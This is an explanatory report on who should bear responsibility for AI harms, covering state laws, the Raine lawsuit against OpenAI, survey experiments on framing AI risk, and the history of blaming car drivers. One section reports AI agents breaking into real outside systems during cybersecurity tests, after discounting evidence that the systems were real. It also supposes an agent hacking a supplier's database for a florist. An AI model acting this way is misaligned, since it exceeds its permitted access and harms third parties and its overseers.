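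Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not the model was used in a risky setting. This is close to the case for regulating use. But he also warned that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, which is a reason to put duties on more developers, and he wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. That December, a16z's *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, an essay by Casado, argued instead that anxiety about AI was drowning out legitimate worries about overreach and regulatory capture, in which large companies shape the rules to suit themselves.

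### Why the developer

The case for developer responsibility is older than AI. In 1944 the Supreme Court of California ruled for Gladys Escola, a waitress injured when a bottle of Coca-Cola exploded in her hand. Justice Roger Traynor wrote separately that the maker should pay even if nobody could prove it had been careless. He reasoned that a manufacturer can anticipate and guard against some hazards that the public cannot. In 1963 the court adopted strict liability for defective products, which requires the injured person to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was negligent.

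The legal scholar Guido Calabresi later put the idea in economic terms, arguing that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Suppose a fault in a model will cause $50 million of harm next year. The developer could fix it for $5 million, or each of the 10,000 businesses that use the model could install a $2,000 filter, at a total cost of $20 million. If the developer has to pay for the harm, it will fix the fault. If the businesses have to pay, each faces an expected loss of $5,000 and will buy a filter, so the same protection costs four times as much. If the loss falls on 10 million customers, at an average of $5 each, most will do nothing and the harm will occur.

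The gap in knowledge between developer and customer may be wider with AI than it was with bottles. The developer chose the training data, ran the tests and can often see how people use the model, while a customer sees only a text box. The developer also collects the revenue from an early release, so if other people bear the losses, it has a reason to release too soon.

The same reasoning can also support holding users responsible. A landlord who uses a general model to reject tenants knows what he is asking it to do and which laws apply to him. To stop him, the developer would have to recognise every form such a request could take. Calabresi's test therefore supports making developers pay for some harms but not others.

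Several proposals would apply product liability to AI. In September 2025, senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products under federal law and let injured people sue developers over defective design or inadequate warnings. The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee. The European Union has gone further with its revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software, including AI. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. Under the directive, a court may presume that a product was defective if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, which partly addresses the concern about open models.

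A company cannot pay more in damages than it owns, so the threat of liability gives it too little reason to guard against a loss many times its value. This adds to the case for duties that apply before anyone gets hurt.

California's SB 53, also by Wiener, is the weaker successor to SB 1047. Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto, following an AI policy report from a group that Li helped lead, and it has been in force since 1 January 2026. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models above the 10^26 threshold must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law protects certain employees who report dangers, and the state can seek penalties of up to $1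 million per violation. The law does not ban the release of an unreasonably risky model, and it largely holds each company to a standard that the company writes itself.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred large developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that removed this ban and brought the law much closer to California's. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident and will face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

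Both states therefore kept the principle that developers owe the public something before release, and dropped the power to stop one.

### The Raine family and OpenAI

Adam Raine, whose death the Seismic Foundation used as an example, died by suicide in April 2025 at 16. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork and later told it about his suicidal thoughts. In August 2025 his parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco. They made seven claims in their *Complaint*, including defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death, and asked for a jury trial.

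According to Fortune (2025), the parents allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations had become but let them continue because the company put engagement ahead of safety. Their lawyer, Jay Edelson, said the trial would be about whether OpenAI and Altman "rushed a dangerous version of ChatGPT to market". The case for developer responsibility here is that the company had the warning signs, could have acted on them and gained from the early release, while Adam's parents knew nothing about the conversations until after he died.

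OpenAI responded in court that November, calling the death a tragedy but denying that ChatGPT had caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. It blamed any harm to which ChatGPT may have contributed on Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". It cited terms that barred under-18s from using the service without a parent's consent, barred anyone from using it for suicide or self-harm, and had users accept that they relied on it at their own risk.

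Edelson called the filing disturbing. He said OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (Carrier Management, 2025). OpenAI replied publicly that the family had quoted selected parts of the chats. The company had given the court the full transcripts under seal, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide*.

The better case for user responsibility is about causation, and it doesn't require blaming a distressed boy. If Adam had been suicidal for years, had looked for information elsewhere and had repeatedly got around the chatbot's warnings, he might have died whatever OpenAI did. A jury would need the sealed transcripts to judge that. The argument from the terms of use is much weaker, because it is hard for a company to call self-harm an unforeseeable use of its product when its own rules forbid it. Product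 liability law generally expects manufacturers to plan for misuse they can foresee, and a 16-year-old ignoring the small print is highly foreseeable.

The numbers from each side should also be read carefully. *Litigation Case Study*, from the Center for Humane Technology, which advised the family's lawyers, includes the claim that ChatGPT mentioned suicide six times more often than Adam did. That figure and OpenAI's 100 referrals could both be accurate, and they may overlap, since a message that urges someone to call a suicide helpline mentions suicide.

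It is also unclear what a safe chatbot would have done. Ending the conversation might protect one teenager but leave another with nobody to talk to. After the family sued, OpenAI announced changes, including parental controls and alerts for parents when a teenager may be in distress. The family's supporters can point out that OpenAI could apparently have introduced these measures earlier.

No court has yet decided who is right. In February 2026 a judge granted a petition to coordinate 12 suits against OpenAI, including the Raines'. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reported that the suits would wait until the court assigned a trial judge. Judge Ethan Schulman now has the cases, and in August he approved a team of lead lawyers for the plaintiffs. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's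 Suicide* (2026) reported that the group had grown to 33 suits by 1 December. A central question is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would exempt it from strict product liability and require the families to prove negligence.

Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes an earlier Florida suit against the chatbot company Character Technologies. In May 2025, a federal judge let claims of defective design go ahead but left open whether the chatbot was a product. The parties later settled.

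Other suits against OpenAI involve users who did intend harm. After a woman sued over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reported the company's response that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn. That defence is harder to make over the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Michigan Public (2026) reported the families' allegation that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" and never told the police. Later suits, described in OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), allege that public relations officials overruled a safety team that wanted to alert the authorities, which OpenAI disputes. If the families are right, the shooter is no less guilty, but the claim that only the user knows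 what he intends fails in this case. However, a duty to report would require the company to watch private conversations, and it would sometimes send the police to the homes of harmless users, such as novelists.

### When no user wanted the harm

In all these cases a person asked for something dangerous, but in 2026 several companies disclosed cases in which nobody had. In July, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, began the attack on Hugging Face that alarmed Dario Amodei. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September, describes four cases in which the company's Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had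 discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. CNN and *The Indian Express* reported that Meta and Google had confirmed break-ins by their own models.

A supporter of user responsibility can reasonably reply that the developer or its contractor is the user in a test. It ran a powerful tool carelessly and damaged someone else's property, so the victim can sue under ordinary negligence law. On this reading, "regulate use" covers the incidents without any new rule on development.

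The reply works less well after release. Suppose a florist asks an agent to find a cheaper supplier, and the agent breaks into a wholesaler's database to compare prices. The florist did not want this and had no practical way to predict it. Prosecutors would struggle to charge anyone, since laws against hacking generally require intent. The law could hold the florist liable anyway, as it can the owner of a dog that bites, but many small businesses would then stop using agents or demand that the developer cover their losses. Perault's hammer analogy does not fit this case, because the agent selected the database without the florist's direction.

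California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law does not set out which of them should pay, and they can still dispute causation, foreseeability and each other's share of the fault.

State governments and campaigners are now testing in court how much responsibility developers bear for harm. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, mainly over safety claims they call unfounded. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the suits also cite the danger of agents acting against the user's intention, and that Iowa added a separate count over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents.

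In November, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's unfair competition law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that OpenAI did not discover its July incident until days afterwards. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the groups want the court to halt further development. Such an order would go far beyond SB 53 or the RAISE Act. No trial has tested the plaintiffs' claims.

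The incidents also expose a gap in laws that focus on release, since the break-ins happened during testing. SB 53 covers some of companies' internal activity, but the loss-of-control incidents it requires developers to report are those that cause death or bodily injury, so a break-in that hurts nobody might not count. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed was broader. It would have required developers to report a model acting on its own, rather than at a user's request, if this was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

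Developers have a fair objection to heavy penalties here. They ran the tests partly to find dangerous behaviour, and some of the public evidence exists because they disclosed what went wrong. A company that expects a lawsuit after each disclosure may test less or keep quiet. A mandatory reporting rule discourages companies from keeping quiet, since that would also be an offence, but it does less to stop them from cutting back on testing.

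### Dividing responsibility

Most AI reaches people through a third party, such as a bank, a clinic or a shop that builds a service on a developer's model. Suppose an online pharmacy does this and removes the model's standard warnings to shorten its answers. The developer knew that the model sometimes missed dangerous combinations of medicines. A customer gives a false answer about what he is taking and becomes ill. It would be odd to hold only one of the three responsible.

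Many American courts can already divide fault. If a jury put the customer's losses at $1 million and assigned 50 percent of the fault to the developer, 40 percent to the pharmacy and 10 percent to the customer, the customer would recover $900,000. Some states make each defendant pay only its share, while others let the customer collect the whole $900,000 from either one, which matters if the pharmacy has gone bankrupt.

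The European Union's AI Act divides duties before any harm occurs. A company that provides a high-risk system has to manage its risks and document how it works, while a business that deploys the system has to follow the instructions and assign someone competent to oversee it. The AI LEAD Act would also divide liability, and a business that substantially modified or intentionally misused a system could be held liable as if it were the developer.

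Dividing fault among developers, businesses and users matches how accidents usually happen, but it lets each of them blame the others. If a pharmacy's app uses a developer's AI model, the pharmacy can't inspect the model, the developer may never see the app, and the customer can't inspect either. A large developer can also use its contracts to push the cost of harm onto small businesses that have no power to negotiate. Dividing fault fairly therefore requires records of what the developer found in its tests, what it told the pharmacy and what the pharmacy changed.

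People who hold these views will judge the same safety requirement differently. Someone who puts responsibility on users will want well-funded prosecutors and clear penalties for misuse, and will see a mandatory test of whether a model can help make bioweapons as a burden on honest developers. Someone who puts it on developers will see the test as the easiest way to stop the harm, and may want a regulator to be able to block a release if the model fails. A supporter of divided responsibility might require the developer to test the model's general abilities and the pharmacy to test its own app, and would object to a law that made either do both.

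People who hold users responsible and people who hold developers responsible have less reason to disagree about incident reports. A prosecutor who wants to punish misuse needs evidence of what happened, and so does a jury that has to divide the blame. a16z already accepts some form of transparency standard for models. The power to stop a release is much harder to agree on, because anyone who thinks harm begins with the user's decision will see using that power as punishing a company before anybody has done anything wrong.

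## Which description of the danger wins support for safety rules

People who read about the risk of extinction from AI become somewhat more worried about it and stay about as worried as before about the harm AI is already doing. In one fairly small experiment, they also became more supportive of a federal regulator. Seismic's staff expect extinction warnings to make people defensive, and critics expect them to draw attention away from present harm, but these early results weigh against both predictions. It is less clear whether a text about extinction wins more support for a safety law than a text about jobs or children.

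### Extinction headlines and present worries

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction argument with 10,800 people across three survey experiments. One group read five headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to human existence. Another read five about present problems such as bias and misinformation, and a third read five about AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the quality of the writing similar across groups.

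The first study, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. All of them came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and nobody could take part twice.

Hoes and Gilardi preregistered the studies, meaning that they recorded their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance. This makes it harder to search through the results and present a lucky finding as the expected one. They registered 69 hypotheses, which creates a problem of its own. If no headline had affected anybody, about three of the 69 tests would still have passed the usual 5 percent threshold by chance. They therefore reported adjusted P values, which set a higher bar when there are many tests. (A P value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect.)

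In the first study, people rated how likely it was that AI would "cause or be capable of causing" various harms. Hoes and Gilardi then realised that this question mixed several things together. In the second study they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. The third study included all three measures. These were the effects of the extinction headlines, where a positive number means a higher rating:

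| What people rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of present harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
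| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of present harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

An effect of 0.25 on a five-point scale is equivalent to a quarter of readers moving up one point and the rest not moving. The effect is modest, but it came from only five headlines.

Six of the last seven numbers are positive, though most are too small to distinguish from zero. If extinction headlines distracted people from present harm, all seven should be negative. The only negative number, −0.42, comes from the second study, where people who had read about extinction thought that present harms would matter less if they occurred. This may be because a biased hiring tool looks minor next to the end of humanity. But the effect narrowly missed the significance threshold after adjustment, and it did not reappear in the third study.

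The failure to replicate does not seem to be due to a small sample. The 95 percent interval in the third study, calculated from the published P value, runs from about −0.18 to +0.40, which excludes −0.42. Chance is still the simplest explanation for the different results, although the two studies also differed in other ways. The second included Britons, and each participant rated only one randomly chosen statement about present harm, whereas participants in the third rated all of them.

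Participants thought AI was more able and more likely to cause present harm than existential harm, even after reading about extinction. Gilardi put it more strongly in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that people were "much more worried about present risks". Yet participants rated the impact of the two kinds of harm as roughly equal. Someone picturing the death of everyone on Earth would probably not rate its impact about the same as that of biased software, so many participants may not have taken the existential statements literally.

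These results concern individuals and do not show whether talk of extinction crowds other harms out of newspapers and legislative hearings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on describing AI in human terms, treats the finding as evidence that such talk does not distract individuals from other harms, but leaves open how it affects funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

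None of these ratings measures support for a law. Hoes and Gilardi came closer by asking whether people would support and sign a petition for responsible AI development and, in the second study, by asking about AI governance and policies. However, the article's main text only lists these questions among its 19 outcomes, and its conclusions are about perceptions of risk.

### Frightening and hopeful warnings

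Johanna Roniger reported effects on support for rules in a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford. She ran the study over one summer, in 2023 or soon after, using questions modelled on 2023 polls by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. She randomly assigned 1,200 American participants to a control group or to one of three groups that each read a different article about AI.

All three articles warned that future AI could lead to a catastrophe, either because someone misused it or because it got out of control. One described only the dangers. Another was more hopeful and described promising efforts to reduce them, and the third began with fear and moved on to hope. The experiment compares different tones within the catastrophe frame, so it cannot show whether a warning about extinction wins more support than one about jobs.

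The frightening article raised people's sense of the risk the most. On a seven-point scale, 9 percent of its readers called the existential risk "extremely high", compared with 2 percent of the control group (each group had about 300 people). The share who called the risk "extremely low" was a third of the share in the control group. If reminders of death mainly caused people to reject the message, we would expect that share to be higher. Readers found the frightening article less credible than the others, which partly offset its effect.

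Roniger then asked about a federal agency that would regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. All three articles raised support for the agency compared with the control group. Support was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences between the articles were not statistically significant. The articles could still differ in how persuasive they are. With groups of 300, an experiment has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.23 standard deviations, so it could easily miss a smaller one that would matter to a campaign.

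The frightening article had the largest effect on support for a six-month pause on some AI development. The question briefly summarized different opinions about a pause, so people saw more than one side before answering. The most effective tone may depend on the rule, because people who think the danger is close and uncontrolled have a reason to want a pause, while reading about workable precautions gives people a reason to require them.

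Roniger's explanation of her results is similar but less well supported. Participants who felt more fear supported both the regulator and the pause more. Those who thought regulation would be effective supported the regulator more, and those who felt hopeful supported the pause less. She randomly assigned the articles, but not the feelings or beliefs people had after reading them. Someone who already trusts regulators may think regulation is effective and want more of it, whatever the article says.

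The dissertation also used only one article for each tone, so some other property of the texts could have produced the differences. A reader from the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on these dangers, raised this possibility. The only real remedy is to use several texts of each kind. Roniger acknowledged that it was her first study of this sort, that she tested too many things without robust hypotheses, and that she had trouble choosing between statistical analyses. Her funding came from Lightspeed Grants, a programme with ties to the AI safety community.

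Even so, her dissertation is direct evidence that a text about catastrophe can raise support for a regulator. Measuring the size of that increase would take a larger, preregistered experiment.

### Why jobs and children came first

Seismic's October 2025 test of 18 messages seems to show the opposite. Jobs and children ranked first and existential risk ranked last overall, and existential risk ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups. Trippenbach and colleagues weighted the sample by age, gender, region, education and 2024 vote.

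The ranking and the two experiments can all be right, because a message can rank below another and still raise support. Suppose 60 percent of people support a testing law after reading nothing, 66 percent after reading about extinction and 68 percent after reading about jobs. The extinction message would add six points of support, even though the jobs message would add eight. People might also choose the jobs message as the most compelling because it repeats what they already think, without changing their minds, while the extinction message persuades some of them because it is new.

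That second possibility is plausible. In June 2025, Seismic surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland). It found that 57 percent were already worried about AI's effect on jobs and 60 percent about its effect on relationships.

The warning about extinction came last against 17 other messages, but a message can rank last and still win majority agreement in a national poll. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a July 2023 poll of 1,001 American voters, which YouGov ran for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group. The poll used the Center for AI Safety's sentence about extinction as its question, and 70 percent agreed that the risk should be a global priority. In a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, only about 40 percent agreed. Agreeing with a sentence commits people to nothing,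 and the Harvard figure suggests that the answer varies a good deal from one group to another.

One of Seismic's six themes was weapons of mass destruction. Those messages did moderately well, ahead of inequality and mental health, and appealed most to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. A weapon that kills millions is a catastrophe, so respondents did not simply rank present harms above catastrophes. They may find it harder to imagine how AI would cause a disaster than to accept the disaster's size, and most people already have some idea of what a terrorist might do with a virus. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that world events had raised the scores for weapons, which may also be true.

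Responses also differed by age. Respondents aged 25 to 34 were most responsive to messages about inequality, and those aged 35 to 44 paid more attention to mental health than others did. Among 18- to 24-year-olds, existential risk ranked fourth out of six. Messages about children did well even among people without children. Scores for these messages also varied less from one message to the next, so the exact wording would matter less to a campaigner who chose one.

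Seismic's focus groups complicate the case for talking about jobs. Participants cared a great deal about work, and often brought up respect and the fear of being replaceable. But they rarely connected the risk to their own jobs with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. They reacted differently to harm to children, repeatedly mentioning Adam Raine and Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida who also died by suicide, as examples of the worst that could happen. Parents who blame a company may therefore be easier to recruit in support of a law than workers who think they need to retrain.

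A campaign that persuades people that AI destroys jobs could even put some of them off politics. AlphaGalileo's *Perceiving AI as a ‘job killer’ negatively influences attitudes toward democracy* summarises research by a team from LMU Munich and the University of Vienna. The team used survey data from more than 37,000 people in 38 European countries and found that in most of them, the prevailing view was that AI destroys more jobs than it creates. The team also found that holding this view more strongly made people less satisfied with democracy and made them take less part in political debates about future technology.

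Seismic was more concerned about salience, and its evidence there is stronger. In the five-country survey, people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. Legislators can safely ignore a policy that most people support if few vote based on it. If a story about a child makes AI matter more to voters, it could help pass a law without raising the percentage who support it. The message test did not measure this, because participants did not rank AI against other issues before and after reading the messages.

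Seismic also sorted its respondents into 20 clusters to find people who might be easy to mobilise. Members of one cluster, the World Guardians, are older and more affluent than average, vote reliably and sign petitions. Seismic estimates that there are 31 million of them across the five countries, and 60 percent think there is too little regulation of AI. Members of another, the Tech-Positive Urbanites, use AI heavily, protest more than most people and worry about their own jobs. The clusters are a reasonable guide to whom a campaign might approach first, but they don't show which message would persuade each one. They come from the June survey, and the October message test reported its rankings by age, sex and other demographic groups rather than by cluster.

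A campaign may not have to choose one danger. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August 2026 with liberal and conservative men and women. In a dial test, people turn a dial to show how they feel as they listen to a message. The message that worked with both sexes and both ideologies began with current problems, including jobs, data centres and harm to children, then moved to the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face and finally to future catastrophe. This order makes sense because each step makes the next easier to believe. The Hugging Face incident also gave campaigners a real example of AI agents getting out of hand, which they did not have when Seismic ran its test. But a focus group is small, and people who respond warmly to a message may not change their minds about a law.

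### Good news and bad news

Opponents of strict rules often talk about what AI could do for people, so the effect of positive messages matters too. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in a nationally representative online survey conducted before ChatGPT's release. Some participants read a text presenting AI as social progress, and others read one presenting it as Pandora's box. The first group was more supportive of AI on questions about developing, funding and banning it. Pictures of virtual assistants, personal robots or menacing film AIs made no difference by themselves, but they changed the effect of the texts. Support for AI is only loosely related to support for safety requirements, since a person can want more AI and also want companies to test it.

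Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, asked directly about regulation, though not safety regulation. They randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read good news, bad news or nothing about AI and the environment. The good news was that AI could greatly reduce energy use in buildings. The bad news was that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland. Of those given news to read, half saw a version that cited a scientist and half saw one that cited the news media.

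Participants then rated the statement that AI companies should face stricter environmental regulation, on a scale from −100 to 100. The control group averaged about 42. Bad news raised the average by 5.4 points and good news lowered it by 4.2.

Brodeur and colleagues list both changes among their findings, but the effect of good news is not statistically significant even by their own test. They used one-sided tests because they had predicted the direction of each effect. Such tests count only differences in the predicted direction, which halves the P value, and they gave P values of 0.027 for bad news and 0.069 for good news. Ordinary two-sided tests give 0.053 and 0.138, and both results weaken further without the statistical adjustments for participants' characteristics. The evidence is much stronger for the gap of almost 10 points between the good-news and bad-news groups. The tone of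 the news therefore probably affects support for regulation, but it is uncertain whether good news lowers support or the gap comes mostly from bad news raising it.

Bad news moved people's view of AI's environmental impact by 29 points, or about half a standard deviation, but moved support for regulation by only about a tenth of a standard deviation. Many people already wanted stricter regulation, so their support had less room to increase. Others may have accepted that AI uses a lot of electricity but still thought regulation was the wrong response.

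The biggest change in policy views came from a positive text about saving energy in buildings, which raised support for subsidising AI-enabled heating and cooling by 15 points. The subsidy was also about saving energy in buildings, so people may mostly support the policy that matches what they have just read. That would weaken Seismic's hope that concern about jobs or children will carry over into support for rules against catastrophe.

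Other results are more encouraging for Seismic. People who read about AI's electricity use also became 10.5 points more pessimistic about its effect on humanity, though the text dealt only with energy. People who read about efficient buildings became more willing to pay for a chatbot. Apparently people think of AI as one thing, so a worry about one use can spread to others. Whether the source was a scientist or a journalist made almost no difference.

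A text about present harm can also raise support for restrictions without changing what people do themselves. *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents’ educational decisions* reports an experiment in which 482 of 993 respondents read evidence that unrestricted AI tools weaken quantitative skills. Beforehand, most people in both groups thought the tools helped. Afterwards, the informed group on average thought they did harm, and its support for collective restrictions rose, but its demand for AI tools was practically unchanged. Parents may prefer that nobody had the tools but not want their own child to be the only one without them. AI companies describe their own race in much the same way. The result gives some support to campaigners who talk about children, but restricting AI in education is a different policy from making a developer test a model before release.

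### What kind of job loss?

*Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026) draws on a survey, begun in 2024, that asked 24,493 people in 11 countries how strictly governments should regulate AI at work under different scenarios for jobs and profits. Demand for strict regulation was highest when AI destroyed jobs without bringing firms any extra profit, and it fell sharply when AI also created new jobs. People on the left wanted stricter rules than people on the right, but the scenario changed answers across the political spectrum, including among supporters of the radical right.

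This finding helps anyone who wants a message that works across parties, but it also shows how opponents could answer a warning about mass unemployment. They could reply that AI will create new kinds of work, and the survey suggests that people who believe this will want much weaker rules. A warning about engineered viruses is harder to answer, because nobody expects a pandemic to bring compensating benefits.

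The scenarios differ in more than framing, because losing jobs with nothing in return is a worse outcome than having new jobs replace old ones. People who imagine these different outcomes can reasonably want different rules. The rules in question also concerned AI in the workplace. Majorities in all 11 countries surveyed supported a more general measure, an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI, with support ranging from about 60 percent in Italy and South Korea to more than 80 percent in Britain. Where support is already around 80 percent, no description of the danger can raise it much.

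Some surveys show that people with certain worries are more likely to support strict rules, and campaigners sometimes cite these surveys as evidence for a message. Vesely and Kim (2024) surveyed 2,864 people in Germany and Spain for *Survey evidence on public support for AI safety oversight*. They found broad support for strict safety oversight of commercial AI research, and views on it were associated with age, expected job losses and attitudes to risk, among other things.

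As with Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, these associations don't show that worry causes support. A cautious person may favour regulating banks, aircraft and food as well as AI. In their experiment, Brodeur and colleagues randomly chose who received the bad news. A large change in beliefs produced only a small change in support, much smaller than a campaigner might have expected from correlations alone.

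### An experiment that would settle the dispute

The missing experiment would have each group read about a different danger (extinction, engineered weapons, lost jobs, harm to children or losing to China) and compare their support for safety rules with that of a control group that read nothing about AI. None of the experiments above tested a text about losing to China, an argument that opponents of safety requirements often use.

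Each theme would need perhaps ten texts by different writers, so that one clumsy sentence could not spoil its results. Campaigners who believe in a theme should write its texts, because otherwise whoever lost could say that the researchers had chosen a poor example. Everyone would agree on the analysis before anyone saw the data.

Participants would then give their views on several separate laws:

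- a duty to test new models for their ability to help make biological weapons
- a 15-day deadline for reporting serious incidents
- a government power to stop the release of a dangerous model
- an age limit for chatbots
- grants to retrain people who lose their jobs

The first three laws are safety requirements or would enforce one, and the last two are responses that a legislature might offer instead. If Seismic is right about spillover, texts about jobs and children should raise support for the first three by about as much as texts about extinction do. If the texts about jobs and children raise support only for age limits and grants, people who want protection against catastrophe will have to talk about it directly. If extinction warnings backfire, people who read them should support the first three laws less than the control group does.

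Researchers would also have participants rank AI among other political issues to measure its salience. Giving participants a chance to write to a real legislator would help distinguish those who would act from those who merely agree.

Detecting a three-point effect requires at least 4,000 people per group, so the experiment would need nearly 25,000 people for all six groups. That is expensive but feasible, since Sacchi and Buzzelli used a survey of about that size. A smaller version could drop some of the themes, but it should keep the laws separate. Roniger's results for the regulator and the pause, and Brodeur's for regulation and subsidies, suggest that the most effective description will depend on which law people are asked to support.

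## What cars, cigarettes and climate showed about blaming users

Car makers, tobacco companies and oil companies have all blamed their customers for harm, much as some opponents of AI safety requirements blame users. The companies' statements are fairly easy to document, but it is harder to find out whether blaming customers made people less willing to support rules for the companies. Most of the good experiments on that question are about climate change.

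### One poor person, or poverty in general

In the 1980s the political scientist Shanto Iyengar ran experiments on television news and blame, and reported them in *Is Anyone Responsible?* (1991). He showed residents of Long Island, New York, a videotape of news stories and varied one story from group to group. Some viewers saw a report about a particular poor person, which Iyengar called an episodic frame, and others saw a report about poverty across the country, which he called a thematic frame. Afterwards he asked them what caused poverty and what could reduce it. They answered in their own words, so no list of answers could suggest an explanation.

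Viewers who had seen a report about one poor person were more likely to hold the poor responsible. Viewers of the general reports pointed to failed government programmes, the political climate or the economy (Springer and Harwood, 2023). Iyengar (1996) argued in *Framing Responsibility for Political Issues* that television relies so heavily on single cases that it leads people to blame private individuals for national problems and overlook what political leaders did or failed to do.

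The effect varied by issue. Viewers mostly blamed unemployment on the economy whichever kind of story they saw, probably because they already explained it that way. For crime and poverty, the race of the person in the story also made a difference.

Changing whom people blame does not necessarily change which policies they support. Springer and Harwood reasoned that people who see general coverage of welfare should be less willing to cut government programmes, but found only partial support for this in earlier research. People do respond to single cases, however. In a 2007 experiment by Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic, people gave an average of $2.38 to charity after reading about one hungry girl and $1.14 after reading statistics about hunger. Telling one child's story may therefore raise more money but still leave people thinking the problem is a private misfortune.

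That risk probably depends on whether the story includes someone else to blame. Iyengar's reports on poor people did not feature a company that had caused their poverty. In a report about a driver impaled by his steering column, the carmaker is an obvious other candidate for blame.

### Cars

Until the mid-1960s, American road safety policy focused mostly on drivers. Police enforced speed limits, schools taught driving, and the National Safety Council urged everyone to take care. People in the field joked that the most dangerous part of a car was "the nut behind the wheel". *Corporate practices and health*, a review of how companies affect public health, describes a long history of car makers avoiding stricter rules by blaming drivers, in disputes over vehicle standards, speed limits, seat belts and airbags.

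Drivers did cause many crashes, so critics of blaming drivers separated the cause of the crash from the cause of the injury. Hugh DeHaven, who had survived a plane crash as a trainee pilot in 1917, studied people who had lived through falls from great heights. He concluded that the human body can survive enormous forces if whatever it hits spreads them out. His research project at Cornell University later collected reports of car crashes to find out which parts of the car caused the injuries. William Haddon, a physician at New York's state health department, argued that researchers should study crashes as epidemiologists study disease, looking at the vehicle and the road as well as the person.

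On this view, who caused the crash mattered little. The rigid steering column that killed a drunk driver when he hit a tree would also kill a sober driver who skidded on ice. No one could persuade every driver to be careful on every trip, but a manufacturer had to redesign the column only once.

Ralph Nader, a young lawyer, brought these ideas to a large audience in *Unsafe at Any Speed*, published in November 1965. He accused manufacturers of putting styling and cost ahead of safety. In the opening chapter, he said the Chevrolet Corvair's rear suspension could make drivers lose control. He also attacked the safety organisations for concentrating on drivers, which he thought protected the industry from questions about its designs.

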